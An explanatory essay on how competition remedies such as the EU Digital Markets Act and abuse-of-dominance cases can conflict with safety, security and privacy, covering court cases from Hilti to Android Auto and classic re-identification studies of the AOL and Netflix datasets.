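# Conflicts between competition remedies and AI safety, security and privacy

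## Competition remedies and the risks they can create

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival search engines anonymised records of what people search for and which results they click. Google answered in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that the order would leave private searches "exposed to unfamiliar companies". In September it appealed to the EU's General Court (Mint, *Google challenges EU search-data order*, 2026).

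The dispute is one instance of a general problem. Competition authorities correct market power by imposing competition remedies, which are duties or structural changes that make a firm share data, open its systems, supply its rivals or split up. Many remedies give more people or companies access to something that one company held. This is intended and usually harmless. But search records are private, as is much of what an app can see once it has deep access to a phone, and some AI models could help an attacker. A remedy that covers such things may help competition but work against privacy (people's control over information about themselves), security (protection from attackers) or safety (the avoidance of serious harm from a technology, whether through accident or misuse).

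### Case-by-case enforcement and fixed duties

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, covers cartels, mergers and the conduct of very powerful individual firms. Its conflicts with safety and privacy arise mostly over that conduct.

The EU's central rule is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids abuse of dominance. Dominance itself is lawful, but a dominant firm has a special responsibility for the competition that remains, so conduct that would be unremarkable in a small firm can be illegal in a dominant one. An authority can open a case after a complaint or on its own initiative. The European Commission's *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021) explains that officials first define the relevant market, because a firm can be dominant only in a particular market, and assess whether the firm dominates it. They must then show that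 its conduct restricts competition. The firm may respond with an objective justification, the defence that its conduct was necessary and proportionate for a legitimate aim such as safety. The conduct counts as an abuse only if that defence fails, according to LexisNexis' *EU antitrust*.

The nearest American offence is monopolization, under section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890. A plaintiff must prove in court that a firm has monopoly power and that it won or kept that power by excluding rivals rather than by offering a better product. If the plaintiff succeeds, the judge decides the remedy.

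This way of working is slow. In July 2016 the Commission opened proceedings over contract terms for Google's AdSense, a service that puts search advertisements on other companies' websites. The terms limited or banned advertisements from AdSense's competitors. The Commission fined Google almost €1.5 billion in March 2019. The General Court annulled the decision in September 2024 because, the court found, the Commission had not looked closely enough at matters such as how long the contracts ran. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advises the Court of Justice, has since recommended sending the case back for a new decision, as the Society for Computers & Law reports in *General Court erred in finding Commission had not shown that Google's contract terms for AdSense harmed competition*. Google dropped or changed the terms two months after the proceedings opened, which probably limited the harm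 from the delay, but by then the infringement had, on the Commission's account, lasted ten years.

Impatience with that pace was one reason for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU regulation of September 2022. It imposes fixed duties on the largest digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, without requiring proof of abuse. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes gatekeepers as large platforms that form an important gateway between business users and consumers and can therefore become a bottleneck. The European Parliament's *Digital Markets Act* more bluntly uses the phrase "private rule-maker". A company is normally designated a gatekeeper if it runs a "core platform service", such as a search engine, app store, operating system, browser or social network, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.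 It must also have an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. The Commission designated eight Google services in September 2023, and Google has had to comply since March 2024.

Articles 5, 6 and 7 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) set out the duties. Those in Article 5 apply as they stand. The European Commission may spell out the duties in Article 6 further, including the duty to share search data and the duty of interoperability, the ability of one firm's product to work with another's systems and features. Article 7 covers interoperability between messaging services. The Commission spells out a duty for one gatekeeper by issuing a specification decision, a binding text that sets out in detail how the company must comply. The decision itself carries no fine, but breaking a duty can lead to one. A week after the search-data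 order, the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced penalties against Google for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting businesses that wanted to point customers to cheaper offers outside its app store.

The United Kingdom's approach falls between the two models. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designates a firm as having "strategic market status" and then writes conduct requirements specific to that firm.

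Fixed duties are faster, but not by as much as the decision dates suggest. The European Commission opened and closed the Google search-data proceedings within six months in 2026, but only after two years of talks with Google's parent company, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google's lawyers have asked the court for interim relief as well as annulment, the law firm Macfarlanes notes in *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) expect rules that bind in advance to work better on AI than antitrust enforcement after the event, partly because waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves in the economy and in politics.

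They are probably right about speed, but the choice of method also changes the stage at which safety is considered. In an abuse case, officials or judges weigh the firm's safety reason before they conclude that it did anything wrong. Under a fixed duty, the legislature has already decided that rivals should have access, so the argument is about the terms. A real danger can still count, but it will tend to lead to conditions on access and only rarely to a refusal.

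### What the remedies change

A fine punishes a firm but leaves the market largely unchanged. The European Commission has fined Google more than €8.2 billion for breaches of competition law since 2017, and Google has appealed every fine, according to IT-Online's *Europe requires Google to share data* (2026). Wolfgang Oels, who runs the search engine Ecosia, told IT-Online that fines alone cannot fix a monopoly. Ecosia hopes to receive data from Google, so he has an interest in the matter, but the history of the AdSense case is consistent with his view.

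Remedies differ in how they affect risk. A conduct remedy requires a firm to act in a certain way, such as dropping an exclusivity clause or ranking rivals' services by the same criteria as its own. It seldom creates a danger because it does not move data, models or machines. The exception is conduct that both hampered rivals and protected users, such as a privacy setting that deprives competing advertisers of data. Banning such conduct also removes the protection.

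An access remedy makes a firm supply rivals with data, a model, a system feature or computing power. The terms of access matter because a firm that must share can still charge a ruinous price, deliver the data late, or remove so much of it that rivals no longer want it. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore treat open access, non-discrimination and rate regulation together, as tools that legislators have long used on networks and utilities. Search data is the current example, where Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* notes that the EU regulates access through the DMA while American courts have been working on similar remedies. Access remedies cause most of the privacy and security problems because their purpose is to give others access to a firm's data or systems.

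Structural remedies change ownership, through a breakup or the sale of a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and propose, among other things, structural separation, which keeps a firm that controls one layer out of another. Structural remedies change the number of independent owners, each of whom decides how careful to be and how fast to move, but they do not require anyone to give secrets to a competitor. They are also the hardest kind of remedy to undo.

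### How a remedy can raise a risk

Nearly all the objections that firms and safety researchers raise against competition remedies have the same form, whether the remedy concerns a dataset, a phone permission, a model or a stock of chips.

1. The remedy widens the circle of those who hold X.
2. The harm that X does depends on who holds it.
3. Therefore the remedy raises the harm.

The conclusion follows from these premises if we also assume that the new holders add danger and that the remedy does not reduce danger elsewhere by a larger amount. For example, if each holder independently has a probability *p* of leaking or misusing X in a given year, the chance of at least one incident among *n* holders is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one per cent, the yearly risk is one per cent with one holder and about 9.6 per cent with ten.

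Holders differ in how careful they are, however. If nine careful holders each carry a risk of 0.1 per cent and one careless holder carries a risk of 5 per cent, the combined risk is about 5.9 per cent, nearly all of it from the careless holder. Who receives access therefore matters more than how many do, at least while the group stays small. The calculation also leaves out how bad an incident would be and whether anyone could reverse it. An authority that withdraws an order cannot recall copies already handed over. Google's complaint of "irreversible harm", reported in Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), has some force for that reason, whatever the merits of the rest of its case.

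Applying the same argument to AI models requires a few definitions. A hazardous capability is a model's ability to do something that could seriously help an attack, such as a cyber or biological attack. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Open weights are trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, that the developer has released for anyone to download, run and modify. Narechania and Sitaraman contrast open weights with access through an application programming interface (API), where a customer's software sends requests to a model that the customer never possesses. A supplier who runs an API can watch for misuse and cut a customer off, but can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights.

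The argument that a competition remedy would harm safety, security or privacy can fail if the harm is small, a safeguard would remove it, or the firm is using it as a pretext.

The harm from a remedy should be measured against the world without it, where whatever the remedy makes the dominant firm share may already be for sale, in the hands of the firm's chosen partners, or leaking from the firm itself. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, made a similar argument at an American workshop in May 2024. The Department of Justice's *Promoting Competition in AI* summarises his remarks. He compared AI models to electric motors, which drive blenders and dialysis machines and also guide bombs, and argued that governments should regulate the uses and not the motor. He joked that somebody could use AI to make a bioweapon, but could use a spreadsheet too. This assumes that a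 model adds little to what an attacker already has. Researchers have to test that assumption again with each generation of models, because it may soon stop being true.

Safeguards work on different parts of the risk. Anonymisation alters X itself, screening keeps out the careless holder in the calculation above, and audits and limits on use lower the chance that a holder misbehaves. Critics of the EU's orders accept access with safeguards but dispute how much protection to require. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap: How the EU Is Regulating AI Into Insecurity* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, proposes tiers: ordinary app-level access for everybody, deep access to a phone's system only with a security certificate, and search data only with privacy safeguards that satisfy the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. A safeguard can be so strict that it defeats the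 remedy, as when anonymisation removes the records that a rival needs. Officials may also disagree about whether a safeguard works. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* warns that a national data protection authority could find searchers identifiable even if Google and the recipient have carried out every measure that the Commission prescribed.

People often suspect that a firm's warnings that a remedy is dangerous are a pretext, because the firm stands to lose from the remedy. Karen Croxson of the CMA told the American workshop that powerful firms might restrict access to the inputs for AI models to shield themselves from competition. At the same workshop, David George, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, complained of "safety-ism" and called much of it an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning bending rules to suit the companies they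 are meant to restrain. In the search dispute, Boris Lecoeur, who heads the French search engine Qwant, accuses Google of using "excessive anonymisation thresholds" as a delaying tactic. Lecoeur and George have interests of their own, since Qwant wants the data and a16z invests in start-ups that compete with the largest firms.

A firm with a selfish motive for warning of a danger may still be right about it. The firm usually knows more than anyone else about how its systems fail, so its evidence is the best available but also the least impartial. Looking at how the firm behaves when competition is not at stake is more useful than speculating about its motive. Its warning deserves less weight if it gives the same data to partners it chooses without the precautions it demands of rivals, or if a milder precaution would work as well.

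### Where competition serves safety and privacy

Leaving data with the dominant firm is often not the safe option. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that some of the most prominent worries about AI, including privacy, may be partly a result of market structure. Users who dislike how a company treats their personal data can punish it only by leaving, so if they have no alternative, the company loses little by collecting more. Rivals can make privacy a selling point. The Commission lists privacy-focused search engines among the benefits it expects from the Google order, and Lecoeur calls the shared data indispensable for such alternatives to emerge. DuckDuckGo, which sells itself on privacy, has publicly backed the Commission, and a spokesperson called the anonymisation sound, according to Mint. The company stands to gain from the order, but its reputation could suffer if the shared data turn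 out to identify people.

Competition protects people best when those who bear the harm also choose the product and can tell a careful supplier from a careless one. Privacy meets the first condition fairly well and the second only in part, since few users can inspect what a company does with their data. Hazardous capabilities do not meet even the first, because the victims of an attack that a model helped to plan were probably never its customers. A developer that spends more on preventing such attacks therefore gains little in the market and may fall behind rivals that spend less. Competition is thus more likely to protect privacy than to reduce the risk of attacks of this kind.

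Concentration also creates risks when the leading firm behaves honestly. Narechania and Sitaraman observe that if a single company or location supplies some component, its failure could spread to critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Cloud computing, where they count three dominant providers, is close to that position. A supplier can also withdraw its service. Microsoft closed the interface through which other companies' software could query its Bing search engine in 2025, with three months' notice, and Google plans to shut a similar service on 1 January 2027, as IO+ reports in *European search API staan fills gap left by Google and Microsoft* (2026). The same article reports that 96 per cent of European search runs through American engines. Developers who had built AI products on those interfaces had to find substitutes, which varied in quality.

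A market with several suppliers also gives outsiders more to examine. At the American workshop, the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang said that the closed development of leading models had made it harder to work out how to evaluate them, and Ng held that open models are easier to monitor. Supervisors may find a single company easier to oversee, because they can inspect it more thoroughly than twenty and it is clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. That advantage lasts only as long as supervisors have real power over the company, and it is hard to threaten a company with closure when a whole economy depends on it.

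## Safety, security and privacy as defences in competition law

A dominant firm accused of abuse can objectively justify its conduct in two ways, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) on Google's Android contracts. It can show that the conduct was objectively necessary, or that it brought efficiency gains that also benefit consumers and make up for the harm to rivals.

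The efficiency route has four conditions. The gains must outweigh the harm to competition and consumers in the affected markets, they must result from the conduct, the firm must have had no other way to achieve them, and effective competition must survive. This suits safety arguments badly, because the victims of a dangerous product may not be its customers. Firms that plead safety therefore lean mostly on necessity, where the judges' questions come down to these:

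1. Did the firm have a legitimate aim, meaning something other than keeping rivals out? Product safety, public health and the security of a platform can all qualify.
2. Was the conduct necessary, so that the danger would have been greater without it?
3. Could the firm have met the danger in a way that hurt competition less?
4. Was the harm to competition in proportion to the danger?

Judges often merge the last two questions, since a firm that ignored a milder precaution has usually done disproportionate harm as well.

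In *Microsoft v Commission* (2007), the EU's lower court held that the dominant firm must raise the justification and support it with arguments and evidence, and the Commission must then show why they fail. The Commission must therefore investigate a well-documented warning of danger, but a bare assertion has almost no effect.

### Nail guns and milk cartons

The leading case on safety is *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), decided by the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court. Hilti, a Liechtenstein company, was Europe's largest maker of nail guns powered by explosive cartridges. Its guns took cartridge strips that Hilti had patented, and two small British firms, Eurofix and Bauco, made nails that fitted the guns. Hilti refused to sell cartridge strips without a matching quantity of its own nails and gave smaller discounts to customers who bought nails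 elsewhere. It also pressed its Dutch distributor to stop supplying strips and would not honour the guarantee on a gun that had fired another firm's nails. When British patent law entitled the rivals to a licence for the strips, Hilti asked for a fee about six times what the patent office eventually set. In 1987 the Commission fined Hilti 6 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro.

Hilti argued in its defence that the rival nails were substandard and dangerous, and that as a manufacturer it owed a duty of care to the people who used its nail guns. But it had conceded during the Commission's investigation that its conduct was not the least restrictive way to keep its system safe, and that concession would have been enough for it to lose on the third question.

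The Commission argued that the whole defence was a pretext, and its reasons are still a useful guide to spotting one. Hilti never complained to the safety authorities while the rival nails were on sale in Britain. It never wrote to the two makers about the supposed defects or took basic steps to warn its own customers, and it told its salesmen not to criticise competitors' nails in writing. Hilti said it had not gone to the authorities because an official complaint would have hurt the rivals more than its own measures did. The judges rejected this, reasoning that an official ban on nails that really were dangerous would not have deprived the rivals of anything they had a right to, and that if the authorities had refused to act, Hilti would have found it hard to keep making the accusation.

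The judges then laid down a rule that also covers dominant firms acting in good faith. Because Britain had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities with the power to enforce them, they held that a dominant firm should not try to drive out products it considered dangerous or inferior, even if its opinion of them was correct. Hilti would therefore have lost even if the nails had been bad. It also had no studies by independent experts from the years in question, and one of the laboratory reports it brought to court dated from January 1989, more than a year after the Commission's decision.

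The same court applied the rule to food three years later. Tetra Pak, which made machines for filling cartons with milk and juice, held about 90 per cent of the market for aseptic packaging, which is sterile and keeps milk for months without refrigeration. Its contracts required customers to use only Tetra Pak cartons in its machines. Tetra Pak argued that cartons are more sophisticated than bottles, that a technical error could make vulnerable people ill, and that it could protect public health only by controlling the whole process. In *Tetra Pak International SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), the Court of First Instance answered that Tetra Pak could take the milder precaution of publishing the technical specifications a carton must meet, so that dairies could buy any carton that met them. It called the contract terms "wholly unreasonable" as a protection of public health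 and upheld a fine of 75 million ECU.

To show that its contracts did not really restrict trade, Tetra Pak pointed out that its contracts in the United States, where legislation protects health, had no such clause, and that customers there had never used another firm's cartons in its machines. This weakened its case, because if milk was safe in the United States without the clause, the clause was hard to defend as necessary in Europe.

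### When a platform may refuse

Refusing to connect an outsider's product to one's own system looks more defensible than campaigning against another company's products. The judgment in the Android Auto case (C-233/23) shows how far the defence goes. Android Auto puts smartphone apps on a car's built-in screen, and outside developers use Google's templates to adapt their apps to it. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass in Italy, an app for finding and reserving charging points, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A refusal by an undertaking in a dominant position to ensure that…* (2025), Google first answered that only media and messaging apps were compatible without a specific template. Later it also cited security and the need to ration the resources that a new template would require.

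The Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. According to Conventus Law, it reasoned partly that drivers needed to be able to use JuicePass easily and safely at the wheel, which depended on Android Auto. Safety can therefore be a reason against a refusal as well as for it, because a refusal that protects a system may leave users with a worse and riskier workaround.

Google appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 102. In February 2025, the Court ruled that when a dominant firm has built a platform for other companies to use, refusing access can be an abuse even if the company seeking access could survive without it. If no template exists for that kind of app, the firm may refuse if creating one would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be impossible for other technical reasons. Otherwise,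 it must create the template within a reasonable time and may charge an appropriate price for it. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) notes that a platform may therefore have to develop an interface that did not exist before.

The Court of Justice did not test whether Google's security concern was real, because in such references it only interprets the law and leaves the facts to national judges. The law firm Arnold & Porter subtitled its commentary, *The CJEU's Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU in Alphabet and Google* (2025), "Not a Straight Win for the AGCM", referring to the Italian competition authority. Google had meanwhile resolved the issue, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Google loses fight on Android Auto access as EU court backs Italy* (2025). This casts some doubt on whether access was ever dangerous, although the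 engineering may simply have taken time.

The other Android case (C-738/22 P) was about Google's contracts with phone makers. A maker that wanted Google's app store had to sign an "anti-fragmentation agreement" promising not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved. Six of the largest manufacturers refused to develop devices for Fire OS, Amazon's unapproved version, citing those agreements. Google argued that incompatible versions threatened Android's quality and integrity and Google's reputation.

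The General Court rejected Google's defence in 2022. The Commission had not objected to Google requiring compatibility on devices that carried its app store and search app. The abuse was stopping the same manufacturers from also selling incompatible devices, a ban that was not needed to protect the compatible ones. Google could have protected its reputation by using trade marks to keep the names "Google" and "Android" off incompatible devices. It argued that this would not work but gave no detailed evidence. The court did annul the part of the Commission's decision on revenue-sharing deals, and it set the fine at €4.125 billion.

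Google lost its appeal on 2 July 2026, and the fine stands. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed the test and the burden of proof, but did not itself decide whether the integrity of a whole software ecosystem could ever justify contracts of this kind. It hears appeals on points of law only, and it dismissed the part of the appeal about Google's justifications as inadmissible because it found that Google was really disputing the facts. Its press release, *Google Android* (2026), states that the General Court "was entitled to reject" those justifications, which sounds like a stronger endorsement of the reasoning than the full judgment gives.

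### The American rule of reason

American courts consider the same arguments under the rule of reason, which they use to assess most restrictive agreements and, in a similar form, monopolization. The plaintiff must first prove substantial harm to competition. The defendant must then show a procompetitive benefit, meaning one that makes the market work better for buyers. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less restrictive alternative would bring the same benefit. Some courts finish by weighing the remaining harms against the benefits.

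The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence under the Sherman Act in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and make buildings and bridges unsafe. Without deciding whether that was true, the Court held that Congress had already judged competition to be good for buyers when it passed the Sherman Act, so a defendant may not argue that competition itself is unreasonable. It said an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

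The society had some reason for its fear, since a client often cannot tell a sound design from a cheap one. Even so, the ruling barred a private group from suppressing price competition to prevent bad work. It left engineers free to adopt ethical rules that target bad work directly, and legislators free to regulate construction.

Forty-five years later, a defence based on security and privacy succeeded in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023). Epic, the maker of Fortnite, challenged Apple's rules that iPhone users may install apps only from Apple's own store and must make in-app payments through Apple's system. Apple replied that reviewing every app protects users from malware and misuse of their data. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit accepted this as a procompetitive benefit, because many people buy an iPhone for its security and privacy, and the closed system gives them a real alternative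 to the more open Android. Epic proposed adding human review to the model Apple uses on its Mac computers, where users can install software from anywhere once Apple has scanned it. The court found that Epic had not proved this would work virtually as well without significantly higher costs. Apple won on the federal antitrust claims but lost under a Californian statute over its ban on developers telling users about cheaper ways to pay.

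The two rulings are compatible because the engineers wanted to limit competition, which they thought produced danger, while Apple could present safety as a feature on which phone makers compete. American law accepts security and privacy as benefits to the extent that customers want them, so harm to strangers has no obvious place in the analysis. This matters for dangerous technology. If a company excluded a rival to prevent an attack on third parties, *Epic* would be of limited help to its defence and *Professional Engineers* would weigh directly against it.

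In Europe, the dominant firm has to show that no milder precaution would do, whereas in the United States the plaintiff has to show that one would, and Epic lost on that point. The same dispute, with the same evidence about Mac-style scanning, could well have gone the other way in the EU courts. American firms also need the defence less often. Since *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), US courts have been very reluctant to make even a monopolist supply its rivals, so many refusals that would need a justification in Europe are lawful in the United States without one.

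### The exceptions in the Digital Markets Act

The DMA contains no general defence of objective justification. A gatekeeper that considers a duty dangerous has to fit its objection into one of a few clauses, which vary by duty.

| Provision | What it covers | Ground on which the gatekeeper may rely |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(4) | Apps and app stores from other companies | Integrity of the hardware or operating system; protection of users' security through settings that are not switched on by default |
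| Article 6(7) | Interoperability with the features of an operating system or virtual assistant | Integrity of the operating system, assistant, hardware or software features |
| Article 7(9) | Interoperability between messaging services | Integrity, security and privacy of the service |
| Article 9 | Any duty in Articles 5 to 7 | Threat to the economic viability of the gatekeeper's operation in the EU |
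| Article 10 | Any duty in Articles 5 to 7 | Public health or public security |

Under Articles 6(4) and 6(7), the gatekeeper may take protective measures only if they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it justifies them. For apps and app stores, the preamble adds that the gatekeeper must show that no less restrictive means exists. These tests are familiar from Article 102, except that the clauses allow measures to make access safe but not a complete refusal of access. "Integrity" is also narrower than security or privacy. An app that leaves the operating system intact but sends a user's contacts to an advertiser arguably does not affect integrity. Apple has fought the Commission in court over the duties in Article 6(7). Article 6(4) does allow measures to protect users' security, but only as settings that users turn on themselves. Since most people never change a default, this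 gives weak protection to those who know least about the danger.

The duty to share search data in Article 6(11) has no integrity clause, but it does require the gatekeeper to anonymise personal data. Google's objections to the July 2026 order therefore have to be largely about whether the anonymisation is good enough.

Under Article 9 of the Digital Markets Act, the Commission may suspend a duty if, because of exceptional circumstances beyond the gatekeeper's control, compliance would endanger the viability of its business in the EU. This provision does not address public safety. Article 10 is more relevant because it allows the Commission to exempt a gatekeeper from a duty on grounds of public health or public security, either at the company's request or on its own initiative. The Commission must decide within three months of receiving a complete request, may suspend the duty provisionally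 in urgent cases, and must review an exemption at least once a year.

In other areas of EU law, judges generally read "public security" to mean a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. If they read it the same way here, an attack on a power grid would qualify and an ordinary data leak probably would not. Delay also works against a gatekeeper that relies on Article 10, because it has to comply until the Commission agrees with it. Under Article 102, a firm that pleads objective justification normally keeps its restriction in place until the authority decides against it. In the Android case, that decision came more than three years after proceedings opened.

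### When no authority regulates the danger

The rule from *Hilti* works well for nails because someone other than Hilti could test them. It is less clear how the rule applies when the danger is new. Suppose a company dominant in AI models sells access to its latest model through an API, and discovers that the model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. It withholds that capability from a rival security firm, which complains. AI models as such are not on the DMA's list of core platform services, so Article 102 would govern the case. After *Android Auto*, the refusal could be an abuse because the company built its platform for others to use.

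The company would begin with the wording of *Hilti*, where the judges relied on British laws and authorities to hold that "in those circumstances" it was not the job of dominant firms to police safety. It would argue that the reason for the rule disappears where there are no such authorities, and that waiting for a legislature is a poor substitute when a capability appears within months and an attack cannot be undone. The company could also cite *Android Auto*, where the Court of Justice accepted that a platform may refuse access to protect its own security without first asking a regulator. The Commission's 2009 guidance on abuse cases describes setting and enforcing safety standards as "normally" the task of public authorities, which leaves room for exceptions.

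The security firm would answer that this gives the dominant company the widest powers where nobody checks them. The company would profit from the lack of regulation and have a reason to prolong it. Every new technology is unregulated for a while, so an exception for new dangers could cover the markets in which competition is still open. *Professional Engineers* supports the same objection in American law, holding that legislators should decide whether danger is a reason to limit competition. *Android Auto* is also a weaker precedent than it looks, since it protects the platform from the app. Here the platform would be unharmed, and the fear is that a customer might use it to harm other people.

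The factual premise is only partly true in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It does not list which capabilities are too dangerous to sell or which customers may have them. An authority exists, but it has made no ruling that would settle the dispute, and the company could reasonably argue that withholding the capability is how it meets its legal duty to reduce those risks.

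The security firm has the stronger argument about power, and the company has the stronger one about timing. The most sensible reading is that, without a competent authority, the automatic answer in *Hilti* no longer applies but the other questions remain. The company should then have to produce independent tests from the time of the refusal, which Hilti lacked. If it never told the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, about a capability it called too dangerous for a rival, a court could draw the same inference as the judges did about the nails. The company would also have to explain why it could not supply the rival under contract, with identity checks and monitoring.

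The defence would depend largely on whom else the company supplied. If it withheld the capability from everybody, and from its own commercial products, the refusal would look like caution and would hardly distort competition between it and the rival. If it used the capability in its own security product, or sold it to chosen partners whose safeguards were no better than those the rival could offer, the defence should fail. The hardest case is where the company has given the capability to a few trusted defenders so that they can repair their systems first. That is defensible for as long as the repairs take. A court or authority that accepted the defence should set a date to review it, as Article 10 of the DMA does, because a temporary head start for defenders can become a permanent advantage for companies the supplier favours.

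## Why search and chatbot records can identify people

Privacy warnings are easier to test than warnings about a new AI capability, because researchers and journalists have been identifying people in supposedly anonymous records for decades. Some records contain a direct identifier, such as a name, an email address or an identity number. Investigators can also combine many records of one person to build a detailed description from facts that reveal little separately, or match the records with outside data that includes names, such as a phone book or a professional profile.

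In August 2006, AOL, then a large American internet provider, put a search log on a public website for researchers. The log held about 20 million searches by more than 657,000 people. AOL had replaced each account name with a number, but people search for themselves and their relatives, so the searches included names, addresses and Social Security numbers, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AOL Releases The Unfiltered Search Histories Of 657,000-Plus Users* (2006). Each person's number stayed the same, so anyone could read that person's searches from March to May in order. The log also recorded the exact second at which users clicked through to a website, so the site's owner could compare the log with its own visitor records.

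Two New York Times reporters took only days to identify one of the people whose searches were in AOL's file (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006, *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*). She had made hundreds of searches, on subjects from "numb fingers" to a badly behaved dog. The blog TeachPrivacy quotes the searches that identified her, for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people surnamed Arnold, and house sales in one subdivision. The reporters checked these against phone listings and found a 62-year-old widow, who let them print her name. AOL deleted the file after about three days, but copies are still online.

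### Counting clues in bits

No single search identified the woman in Lilburn. Information theory can measure how such clues add up. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question that splits a group in half, and singling out one person among *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. For the roughly 450 million people in the EU, that is about 29 bits. Learning that a searcher lives in a town of 200,000 supplies about 11 bits and leaves about 18 still needed. Once the clues have narrowed the group to 1,000 people, about 10 bits remain.

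Ordinary facts quickly supply the remaining information. Cook calculates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that an American's postcode, sex and full date of birth together carry about 29.7 bits, roughly half of them from the date of birth. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found, using 1990 census data, that these three facts single out 87 per cent of Americans. By the same arithmetic, someone who knows the sex and date of birth of a person in our town of 200,000 has about three candidates left. Technical data can also help identify people. The digital-rights group EFF estimated that the description a browser sends to every website carries about 10.5 bits on average, so only one in 1,500 other users shares it.

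Bits can simply be added only when the clues are independent, and an average hides the people who are most exposed. Knowing that someone lives in a town of 200,000 provides 11 bits, while knowing that they live in a village of 200 provides 21. The blog Low Entropy argues for similar reasons that no single statistic is a good basis for analysing privacy. The arithmetic is best used as a warning that a few seemingly harmless details may be enough to identify someone.

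### The Netflix ratings

In October 2006, two months after AOL's mistake, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with dates but without names. Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films a customer would like. It assured the public that even people who knew all their own ratings probably could not find themselves in the data, because it had released only a sample and altered some entries.

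Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested that assurance in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*. They imagined an attacker who knows a few films somebody has watched, and roughly when they watched them and how much they liked them, as a colleague might. Their program compared these clues with every subscriber's record, giving more weight to obscure films, and accepted the best match only if it scored much higher than the second-best. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days, it singled out 99 per cent of records. For 68 per cent, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Using public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, they also identified the Netflix records of known users, which revealed those users' apparent political preferences.

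The percentages come from simulations that drew the attacker's clues from the dataset itself. They measure how distinctive the records are, not how often a real attacker would have such clues. The simulations do refute Netflix's argument about the sample, because when the researchers removed the target's record, the program usually reported that the person was missing instead of picking somebody else.

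A simplified version of their proof shows why so few clues are enough. Suppose a stranger's record agrees with any one clue with probability at most *q*. It then agrees with *m* independent clues with probability at most *q^m*, so the chance of even one false match among *N* records is at most *N* × *q^m*. If *q* is 0.1, eight clues bring that chance below half a per cent for the Netflix data, and eleven clues do the same for 450 million people. The attacker needs only three more clues for a crowd almost a thousand times larger, so the size of a search log gives people little protection.

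### The long tail and the price of hiding it

Narayanan and Shmatikov's method relies on the long tail, the many unpopular items that together make up most of a dataset. Searches have an even longer tail than films. Millions of people type "weather", but most distinct queries each come from only one person, and Google has said for years that about 15 per cent of each day's searches are new to it. Rare queries are the most likely to contain a name, an address or an odd combination of symptoms.

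Rare queries are also what a small search engine most needs. It receives "weather" often enough to learn which result people want, but it may receive a question about an obscure machine part once a year. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026) reports complaints from rivals that Google's earlier rule, which left out queries that too few people had typed, removed 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries and 30 to 40 per cent of all search volume. The same post points out that a query can be rare without revealing who typed it. "Best climbing gym Vienna 2026" may appear only once, but thousands of people could have written it. This is right about a query on its own, but much less reassuring if a number or time stamp links the query to fifty others from the same person, as in the AOL log.

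Publishers of data have two well-known ways of protecting people, and both are hardest on the long tail.

k-anonymity is the property that every person in a dataset shares their listed attributes with at least *k* minus 1 others. Take a hospital list with four patients from one town, aged 31, 34, 36 and 38. If the hospital replaces each age with "30 to 39", every patient looks like three others, and the list is 4-anonymous. A researcher can no longer study how the illness varies with age within that decade. The protection also fails if all four have the same disease, because anyone who knows that a neighbour is on the list then learns the diagnosis. For long records, it breaks down altogether. Hardly any two people have watched the same fifty films or made the same fifty searches, so a publisher can form groups only by deleting nearly everything, and Narayanan and Shmatikov conclude that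 the method "completely fails" on such data.

Differential privacy adds random noise to published results so that they barely depend on any one person. A procedure *A* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

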